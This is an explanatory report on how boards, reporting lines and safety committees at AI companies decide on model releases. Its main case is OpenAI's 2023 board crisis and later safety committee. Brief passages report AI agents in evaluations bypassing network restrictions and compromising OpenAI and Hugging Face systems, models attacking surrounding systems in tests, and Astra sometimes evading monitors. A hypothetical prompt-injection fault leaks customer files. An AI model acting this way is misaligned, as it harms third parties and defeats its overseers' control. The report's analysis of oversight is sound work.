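# Corporate governance of AI labs and its limits: how reporting lines and boards shape safety decisions at large technology firms

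## How authority runs inside a company that builds AI

Corporate governance is the set of rules, offices and habits that determine who makes decisions inside a company and who can overrule them. A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. Their governance determines whether a new model (the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude) is released on schedule, late or not at all. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) judge in *Who Can Say No?* that outsiders at most AI laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, an interest they disclose.

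### From shareholders to the chief executive

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which has final legal authority over the company. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who hires the other managers. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Delaware's rules are also a fair guide to companies incorporated in other states, since every American state has an equivalent of the central provision of Delaware's corporate law, according to the law textbook Open Casebook.

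Section 141, in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, requires a company's board either to manage the business or to direct others who do. Large companies do the latter. The board keeps only a few decisions for itself: choosing the chief executive, approving strategy and the largest deals, and setting up its own committees. Some major transactions also need shareholders' consent, as the state's guide, *The Delaware Way*, explains. The chief executive normally decides on products, prices, hiring and launch dates. Section 141 has no special rule for releasing an AI model, so a release comes before the board only if the company's own rules require it or the chief executive chooses to bring it.

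Non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them, as Schuett (2022) points out in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*. Section 141 fully protects a director who relies in good faith on an officer's report. A board that believes a reassuring summary has therefore usually done nothing legally wrong, provided it also meets its duty of oversight by making a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks.

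Shareholders with a majority of the votes can normally remove a director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. A company's charter, its founding document, can change that by giving one class of shares the right to elect particular directors. Only that class can then remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust depends on this arrangement. The charter can also give some of the board's powers to another person or body.

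### Votes and public purpose

At most companies, each share carries one vote, according to *Supervoters and Stocks*, a guide from FINRA, the self-regulator of American brokers. Companies with dual-class shares give some shares more votes than others. Suppose the founder and chief executive of an invented AI company, Fernhill, holds 20 million shares with ten votes each, and outside investors hold 80 million shares with one vote each. The founder owns a fifth of the company but casts 200 million of the 280 million votes, about 71%. That makes the founder a controlling shareholder, someone with enough votes to choose the directors that shareholders elect. Delaware's definition also includes a person with as little as a third of the votes, if that person has authority over the business and, in effect, the power of a majority holder.

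Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, found that about 35% of the US companies that went public in 2025 gave some shares more votes than others, compared with about 10% in 2000. Much of the recent growth came from technology firms led by their founders. Adams and Ferreira consider the evidence on whether this hurts investors inconclusive. Chief executives of dual-class companies do not seem to stay in office longer than others, and some theorists argue that separating votes from ownership makes a change of control easier, because a buyer needs fewer shares to get it. These findings concern share value and takeovers, but a safety dispute at Fernhill depends on the founder's power to replace directors who refuse a request.

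OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek long-term value for shareholders and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. Delaware's Court of Chancery explained this difference on July 29, 2026, in a case about a lender short of cash. Shareholders sued after the lender's directors accepted a rescue that let two creditors raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and the court dismissed the claim. Greco and Guarnera (2026) explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that directors of a public benefit corporation need not pursue the highest price regardless of everything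 else. The law protects their balancing decision if it is informed, disinterested, and not one that every person of sound judgment would reject.

This protection would probably shield an AI company's board from its shareholders whether it gave up a quarter's revenue to repair a model or considered the fault and released the model anyway. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. They must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of conference slides, argues more generally that a company's legal form determines who has authority over safety but not how they use it.

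### Reporting lines and the power to stop

Below the chief executive, authority follows reporting lines, the chains of managers who set each person's work and pay and decide whether they keep their job. In Schuett's sample organisation chart for an AI company, research leads and product managers report through middle managers to an executive such as the chief technology officer, who reports to the chief executive. They build the models and manage the risks of doing so. Risk managers and lawyers support and challenge them, and the chief risk officer reports both to the chief executive and to a committee of the board. Internal auditors check everyone's work and report directly to the board, because part-time directors need what Schuett calls "an independent ally in the company".

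Banks and many other firms use this scheme, but Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. In one survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Schuett (2023) later argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI labs should set up internal audit units, partly to give whistleblowers somewhere to go.

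A person or body has the power to stop if it can block or halt a training run, a release or a product without anyone else's consent. Rosenbacke and colleagues exclude anyone who can only recommend stopping, request a delay or publish concerns. A group that assesses and recommends while someone else decides is an advisory body, however senior its members. Some board safety committees, made up of directors assigned to oversee safety, have the power to stop, while others have only a right to be informed. The Delaware Code lets a committee exercise nearly all of the board's powers, but only as far as the board's resolution or the company's bylaws provide.

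Most AI companies' published rules leave final decisions to executives. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. These frameworks state which model capabilities require which tests and safeguards, and who approves going ahead. Ten companies scored 50% or more for describing how they decide whether to proceed, but it was often unclear who held a veto. Only OpenAI and the Korean company Naver scored well for a board committee responsible for AI risk, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover only what companies have written down, and their practice may be better or worse.

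### A fault two weeks before launch

Suppose Fernhill is about to launch a model that carries out office tasks on a customer's computer. Two weeks before launch, its safety team finds that instructions hidden in a web page can make the model send the customer's files to a stranger. This happens in 6 of 300 test runs. A proper repair would take six weeks, but a filter that catches most of the attacks could be ready in time. Customers have signed contracts that start on launch day, and a competitor plans to release a similar product the same month.

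If the safety team reports to the head of product, the finding goes first to the person who is responsible for the launch date and sets the team's pay. That person may well delay the launch. But they can also, in good faith, accept the filter, class the fault as minor and carry on without having to tell anyone higher up. The chief executive then sees one line in a status report, and the board sees nothing. A researcher who objects has to go over their own manager's head.

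If the head of safety reports to the chief executive instead, the chief executive hears about the fault and the contracts together. This is an improvement, since the person deciding at least knows what is at stake on each side. An advisory body might add a written recommendation to wait, but the chief executive can still release the model and can dismiss the head of safety. The board could order a delay, but only if someone told it in time. Once the model is out, the board's main remaining sanction is to dismiss the chief executive, which is a drastic response to one launch.

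*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* cites Raine v. OpenAI, a lawsuit over features of the company's GPT-4o model that allegedly foster psychological dependency in users. The slides recount an allegation that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more testing time in order to launch before a competitor. They also describe a June 2025 episode in which OpenAI's systems flagged a user's account for planning gun violence. A safety team urged the company to notify the authorities, but OpenAI's leaders deactivated the account instead because the case did not meet their internal threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat. The account belonged to the person behind the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada, and seven lawsuits followed.

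If Fernhill's head of safety reports directly to a board safety committee with the power to stop a launch, the committee can hold this one for six weeks, whatever the chief executive prefers. But a committee that meets once a quarter may not meet before the two weeks run out. If the report passes through the chief executive's office first, the directors may read that a filter has dealt with the problem, and the law protects them for believing it. The committee may also be wrong, because its members know the product less well than the managers do. If the filter works, the delay will have brought customers little benefit. The founder, who still holds 71% of the votes, can also replace the committee's members after they stop the launch, and the new members will know why their predecessors were removed.

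### Decisions other than release

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier decisions include which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. By the time Fernhill's team finds the fault, the company has already spent the money on the model and signed the contracts, so stopping costs far more than it would have a year earlier.

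Starting a training run is the earliest large commitment. It uses expensive computing power and can produce abilities that nobody has yet tested for. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore extend the power to stop so that it also covers training runs above a stated amount of computing, and AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) operating outside a closed test environment.

Companies often deploy a model internally, for use by their own staff or systems, before any public release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that far less is known about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on public release. Problems can arise even earlier, during testing, which a committee that reviews only launches would not cover. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got around network restrictions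 and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

Publishing research can spread a dangerous method even if the company releases no product. Schuett lists a policy on potentially harmful publications as a responsibility of research and product managers, so the decision may rest with a research lead who has no part in launches. Supplying a military customer changes who uses a model and for what, though the model itself may stay the same. Sales staff or the chief executive may handle it as a contract. Schuett treats blocking such a partnership as a strategic decision that a board can make.

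A company usually decides how to staff its safety team when it sets its budget, without a particular model in mind. Fernhill learned of its fault because somebody had time to run 300 tests. Among the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, Anthropic's made one named officer responsible for ensuring that the framework had enough resources to be carried out.

### Five questions for every company

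Titles and committee names reveal little about any of this. Five questions reveal more:

1. Who decides? The answer can differ between a release, a training run and a military contract.
2. Who can stop the decision? Only a power to stop counts here, and a right to advise does not.
3. Who can remove the person who stops it? At Fernhill the chief executive can dismiss the head of safety, and the founder's votes can remove the committee.
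4. What information reaches them? It matters who wrote the report, who edited it and whether it arrived while a stop was still possible.
5. Has anyone used the power?

Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop as only a claim until someone has used or tested it. They also warn against treating the number of stops as a score, since frequent stops may come from alert supervisors or from careless earlier work. They prefer to count the decisions that changed after someone challenged them. Companies seldom publish such figures. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), law professor Ellen Aprill says that outsiders struggle to judge a company's governance because the law does not require much disclosure.

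## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive and he returns, November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's co-founder and chief executive. He returned to the job within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Much of what happened inside the company became public only in spring 2026, when directors and executives testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

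### A board with no shareholders above it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, a corporation with a mission but no owners. Donations did not raise enough money, so in 2019 it created a for-profit partnership beneath the nonprofit. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, explain how the nonprofit kept control. It owned a company that was the partnership's general partner, the partner with authority to run the business. Staff and outside investors held stakes in the partnership but did not run it. The same company managed a further subsidiary, in which Microsoft owned 49%. The nonprofit's board therefore controlled every part of OpenAI, regardless of how much others invested.

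Investors accepted this in writing. They agreed that any profits above a cap would go to the nonprofit. The operating agreement warned that the subsidiary "may never make a profit" and advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". When OpenAI announced the partnership, it stated that the mission came ahead of returns for investors and that the nonprofit's board controlled the company.

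OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, so no investor could vote a director out. Its bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any one of them by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. After three resignations, the board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Four votes were enough to dismiss Altman. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held no equity in OpenAI.

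### From Friday to Wednesday

Sutskever had been weighing his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He eventually took them to Toner. In a memo to the board, he also accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, Ortutay and O'Brien report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). A summary of the trial evidence, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, dates the board's vote to Thursday, November 16.

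On Friday the board told Altman on a video call that he was dismissed, five to ten minutes before the dismissal took effect. In its public announcement (OpenAI, 2023), the board said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, as did the director of research and two other researchers. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and largest outside backer, had received almost no notice.

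On Saturday several investors pressed for Altman's return. The press reported that the directors agreed in principle to resign and take him back, then let the deadline for a deal pass.

Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati, whom the board had appointed two days earlier, planned to rehire both men. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch. Two other executives had reportedly turned down offers from the board. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had declined to discuss a possible merger with OpenAI.

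By Monday Microsoft had offered to create a new AI research team for Altman, Brockman and the researchers who had resigned. That day 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees, about 97%, signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the board stepped down. Some later accounts put the number above 750. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday, and Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday, November 22. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. Altman wrote in messages to staff, published as *Sam Altman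 returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, that the company had not lost a single employee and that Microsoft's leaders had been "ready to welcome all of us" if the talks failed.

### What the directors could not command

The directors could choose the chief executive, but they could not make employees work for that person. Employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal put at risk a sale of their shares, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Aprill and colleagues suggest that the employees' letter might have meant more if its signatories had not stood to gain from that valuation.

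Some employees who signed testified that they had reasons other than trust in Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Sutskever said that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. Once a mass departure looked likely, even someone who shared the board's concerns had a reason to sign. The 745 signatures are therefore a poor measure of how many employees trusted Altman, though they do show that almost nobody thought the company could survive under the existing board.

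OpenAI relied on Microsoft for most of its money and computing power, including a $10 billion investment in 2023. Staff who threaten to resign usually have to find new jobs one by one, and a new employer may not have the equipment they need. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff removed both obstacles. If they had left, the board would have kept legal control of OpenAI and its models, but with hardly anyone to run them. The board had no other large backer ready to step in.

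The board also lacked a public explanation. Murati testified that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She wanted Altman to stay, although she accused him of "creating chaos" and of sometimes deceiving her. Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documents behind the board's decision. Both were working for Altman's return within four days of his dismissal.

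Altman's side responded before the board had explained its decision. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Toner wrote on November 29, a week after Altman's return, that the decision had been about the board's ability to supervise the company. She first gave detailed examples in public in May 2024.

### What the directors said they had not been told

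Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million before he left in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had betrayed its charitable purpose for private gain. He also owned a competitor, xAI. His lawyers used the former directors' testimony to attack Altman's honesty, so the jury heard it as part of one side's case. But the testimony was sworn, and several witnesses described similar problems.

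Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media. She said she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things" (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, said the board had voiced "extreme concern" about a release it had not been told about. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her evidence carries less weight by itself. Directors who learn of a launch afterwards cannot ask about testing before the release.

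McCauley described three kinds of concern: Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and complaints from senior managers. She said she had joined the board in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. That structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and by 2023 the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". They also doubted whether they were meaningfully overseeing the for-profit business, and McCauley expected the risks of AI to grow.

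One dispute concerned the board's own membership. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper arguing that the release of ChatGPT had pushed competitors to rush or bypass their own safety reviews. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Altman then misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board. If so, Altman was trying to influence who sat on the board that supervised him. Toner spoke of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, and named no decisive incident.

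Once directors stop believing the chief executive, the reports they normally rely on are of little use. They can replace the chief executive or get information that does not pass through the chief executive's office, such as from the internal auditors Schuett recommends. Sutskever and Murati gave OpenAI's directors such information for a while, but both reported to Altman and depended on the company's survival.

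### The claim about GPT-4 Turbo

The most specific allegation about safety came from Murati. She testified that Altman told her the legal department had said a new model OpenAI was preparing to release did not need to go before the internal safety board that reviewed new releases. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. *The New Yorker* has identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which Altman announced to software developers in the weeks before his dismissal.

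Some accounts of the dismissal confuse Murati's allegation about something Altman told her inside OpenAI with an earlier test in India. Microsoft ran that test with GPT-4, an older model.

Murati spoke with Altman herself and compared his account with Kwon's at the time. She called the difference between the two men a "misalignment", which could describe a misunderstanding. Her testimony does not establish that GPT-4 Turbo was released without a review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released the model unreviewed and had falsely told others that no review was necessary.

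Molo put this version to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had paid at least $300,000 as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer, who had to assume that Molo's account was true, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. The judge had told jurors that lawyers' statements are not facts, and the jury never had to decide what had happened.

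The safety board's reviews may not have been rigorous anyway. Toner testified that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Lopatto, 2026). But even a weak review requires someone to submit the model. If a chief executive persuades colleagues that a release is exempt, the reviewers never see it, and the directors don't hear about it unless one of those colleagues tells them directly.

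### The outside review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and reported in March 2024. According to the summary OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that the directors had acted because trust between them and Altman had broken down, not out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. These findings contradict the popular account that a board focused on safety lost to a reckless company.

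WilmerHale also faulted the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without advance notice to the people whose support they would need, a full inquiry, or a chance for Altman to answer. It found that they had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI. It concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board with three new directors.

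Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board under the deal that restored Altman, oversaw the review. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted that the company published only a summary. Outsiders therefore cannot check the evidence. The summary does not simply vindicate Altman, because WilmerHale judged that the old board's public statement, including its complaint about his candour, accurately gave its reasons for dismissing him. The summary does not state whether the complaint was justified.

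The finding that safety was not the cause is consistent with much of the later testimony. Toner had denied that the board wanted to slow down OpenAI's work. Directors said they could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety procedures, but none has described voting to dismiss him because a particular model was dangerous. Aprill and colleagues argued that a board that no longer knows what the company is doing cannot tell whether the company is serving its charitable purpose, and that OpenAI's purpose included safety. The disagreement is partly about words, since WilmerHale's summary treats trust and product safety as separate matters. But the review weakens any claim that the directors were trying to stop a specific release.

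### Altman's answer and the verdict

Altman testified on May 12, 2026, that he believed himself to be "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and spoke of a breakdown of trust and a "big difference of opinion" with the old board. "I was not trying to deceive the Board," he said, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, and he regretted what he called misunderstandings. Molo also asked about his conditions for returning in 2023, which included the old board's departure and Nadella's approval of the new one, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. Altman replied that he had come back at the board's invitation, because he cared about the mission and the people.

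Six days later the jury decided against Musk after deliberating for about 90 minutes. It found that he had sued too late because he had known about the conduct he complained of as early as 2021, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*. Musk had three years to sue over his claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, and two years over his claim that its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

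The verdict ended Musk's attempt to have a court remove Altman and Brockman from the company's leadership. It did not settle whether Altman had misled the directors. The jury never decided the merits of Musk's claims, which concerned the use of a charity's assets. Altman's honesty towards the board was only supporting evidence.

### Whether a better-prepared board could have held out

A common reading of these events is that boards cannot restrain AI companies. Within weeks of the dismissal, Aprill and colleagues judged that Altman seemed to have gathered so much power that he, not the board, was in charge. On its third anniversary, Stokel-Walker wrote more cautiously that the mechanisms for overseeing these companies may be weaker than they look.

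WilmerHale's findings support the narrower conclusion that this board acted without preparation or allies. Before voting, it could have finished an inquiry, heard Altman's reply and made sure the interim chief executive supported the decision. It could also have given staff a few documented examples on the first day, the kind of justification Murati asked for. Campbell and Sutskever said they signed the letter out of fear for the company, which suggests that a credible plan for keeping it together might have persuaded some staff not to sign, though nobody can know how many.

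Preparing for the dismissal would also have carried risks. If the board had told Microsoft or senior staff in advance, Altman would probably have found out too, and he needed only a day or two to rally investors and employees. A longer inquiry would have depended on witnesses who still reported to him. The share sale and Microsoft's interest in hiring the staff would have existed whatever the board did.

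The directors also chose the most drastic measure open to them, asking 770 people to accept a new leader over a weekend. Holding back one product for six weeks, as Fernhill's committee might, would have been much easier for the staff to accept, and Microsoft would have had little reason to offer everyone a job. OpenAI's board is not publicly known to have tried to block a release in 2023, so its defeat is weak evidence about whether the company would have followed such an order.

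The directors still had their legal power when they agreed to leave in return for some concessions: D'Angelo stayed on the board, Altman lost his seat, and Altman had to submit to an investigation. He regained the seat less than four months later. The directors could have refused to resign and kept lawful control of a company with almost no staff left. To avoid having to choose between resigning and that outcome, they needed the support of employees or Microsoft, both of whom stood to lose a great deal of money if OpenAI faltered.

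## OpenAI's safety committee and its power to stop a release, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI nearly lost its whole staff when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. The board has since gained a smaller power, to hold back a single model, which it exercises through the Safety and Security Committee it set up in May 2024. At first the committee only made recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member (OpenAI, 2024). In September 2024 the board reorganised it under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman left. By February 2025, when OpenAI (2025) published a progress report for the Paris AI summit, the committee could delay a major release until the company dealt with the committee's safety concerns.

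The board gave the safety committee its power to stop a release through a written resolution, which it could also withdraw. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware had OpenAI commit to the two states that the committee would have this power, in return for not opposing the company's restructuring.

### The agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could resist because state law makes them responsible for protecting charities. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After they intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit, now called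 the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on October 27, and Delaware announced closely matching commitments the next day.

Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. Investors therefore cannot vote in directors who are more eager to release models. The Foundation holds these rights through a special class of shares, which only its own board can give up. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission or to create new shares that vote on directors. The Foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control.

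On safety and security matters, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity. This is much stricter than the balancing of interests that Delaware law expects of other public benefit corporations. Directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests, so they cannot count lost revenue as a reason against delaying a launch. But they still judge what the mission requires, and a director could still argue that an early release would benefit humanity or that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead.

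The committee belongs to the Foundation, not to OpenAI Group. On paper, it can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit. The memorandum also provides for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security measures for developing and deploying models.

OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board's 2024 resolution. Lawyers at two advocacy groups, who regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public, criticize this in Not For Private Gain (2026). Without these documents, outsiders cannot tell whether the approval right covers a large training run or staff use of an unreleased model. The lawyers also ask whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

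The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's, but may attend all of the company's board and committee meetings as an observer. The chair receives all the information that the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about safety. The company must supply the Foundation, free of charge, with the staff and resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

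The memorandum requires OpenAI to notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but not before replacing its members. The Foundation's board, on which Altman sits, could apparently replace them without telling anyone in advance.

### Four steps to a release

The committee is the last step in a process set out in OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, which tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability levels. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open up entirely new routes, so it also needs safeguards during development.

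A model on its way to release passes four groups:

1. The safety teams test the model and report what it can do. They advise.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews those reports and recommends safeguards. It also advises.
3. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations. It decides.
4. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decision. It can stop the release.

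The framework refers to "OpenAI Leadership" without naming an officer. Altman heads that leadership, and everyone in the first three steps ultimately works for him, while the committee's members are the only people in the chain who do not depend on him for their jobs. Under the first version of the framework, from December 2023, the chief executive also appointed the advisory group's members for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*.

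As of September 2026, OpenAI had last updated the framework before the restructuring. The framework still described the committee's role as oversight and did not include the power to halt a release below the thresholds. Anyone who read only the framework would conclude that management makes the final decision. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's, states that the committee does.

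Both descriptions can be accurate, since management may decide to go ahead and the committee may then overrule it. A more important uncertainty is whether every release needs the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee objects. If releases go ahead by default, the committee can stop one only if it hears about a problem in time. The phrase "approval right" suggests that every release needs approval, as does Kolter's mention in court of a "final review" of models.

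### The stops on record

Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions it had asked for more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He reported no pushback. Based on this testimony, even Not For Private Gain counts OpenAI as complying with the clause on halting releases.

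The committee has therefore used its power, as Rosenbacke and colleagues' test requires, and has changed the company's plans. But the public does not know which models it delayed, when, for how long or why. The word "requested" also leaves it unclear whether the committee gave an order. If management has agreed to every request, it is still unknown what would happen if management refused one.

#### The August training pause

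On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended automatic monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent.

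OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The Hugging Face attack in July contributed to the decision to pause. Smaller-scale training continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28.

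It is debatable whether the framework required a fuller stop. Not For Private Gain reads it as committing OpenAI to stop further development once it rates a model Critical. In August, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. On September 1, it rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), which also declared the model's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI therefore never publicly described Astra as both Critical and inadequately protected.

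The company had also promised to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, because the existing text specified no safeguards for one. It was still rewriting the document in August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Its staff had to work out the safeguards while the model that needed them was already in development.

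Neither the August 7 nor the September 1 announcement names the person who ordered the pause or the restart, or mentions the advisory group or the committee. The pause was expensive enough to take seriously, since OpenAI said its stricter security rules had caused significant costs and delays. But as far as outsiders know, the people who chose to pause could also choose when to resume.

One new rule gives ordinary staff something close to a power to stop training, testing and other work in progress, though it does not apply to launches. When automatic monitoring detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

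#### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Its Critical rating meant that, with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. At first OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

The case for release rested on better behaviour and stronger safeguards. In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra never did.

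However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. The model's written reasoning is less likely to reveal misconduct, and when testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable.

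The release required someone to weigh better conduct in tests against a reduced ability to catch bad conduct. The framework's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is a matter of judgement. *Path to Astra* uses "we" throughout and does not identify who made that judgement. Under the framework, the leadership should have decided after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. If the safety committee has the final say, it either approved the release or did not stop it. The announcement does not report a vote, conditions or dissenting advice.

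#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

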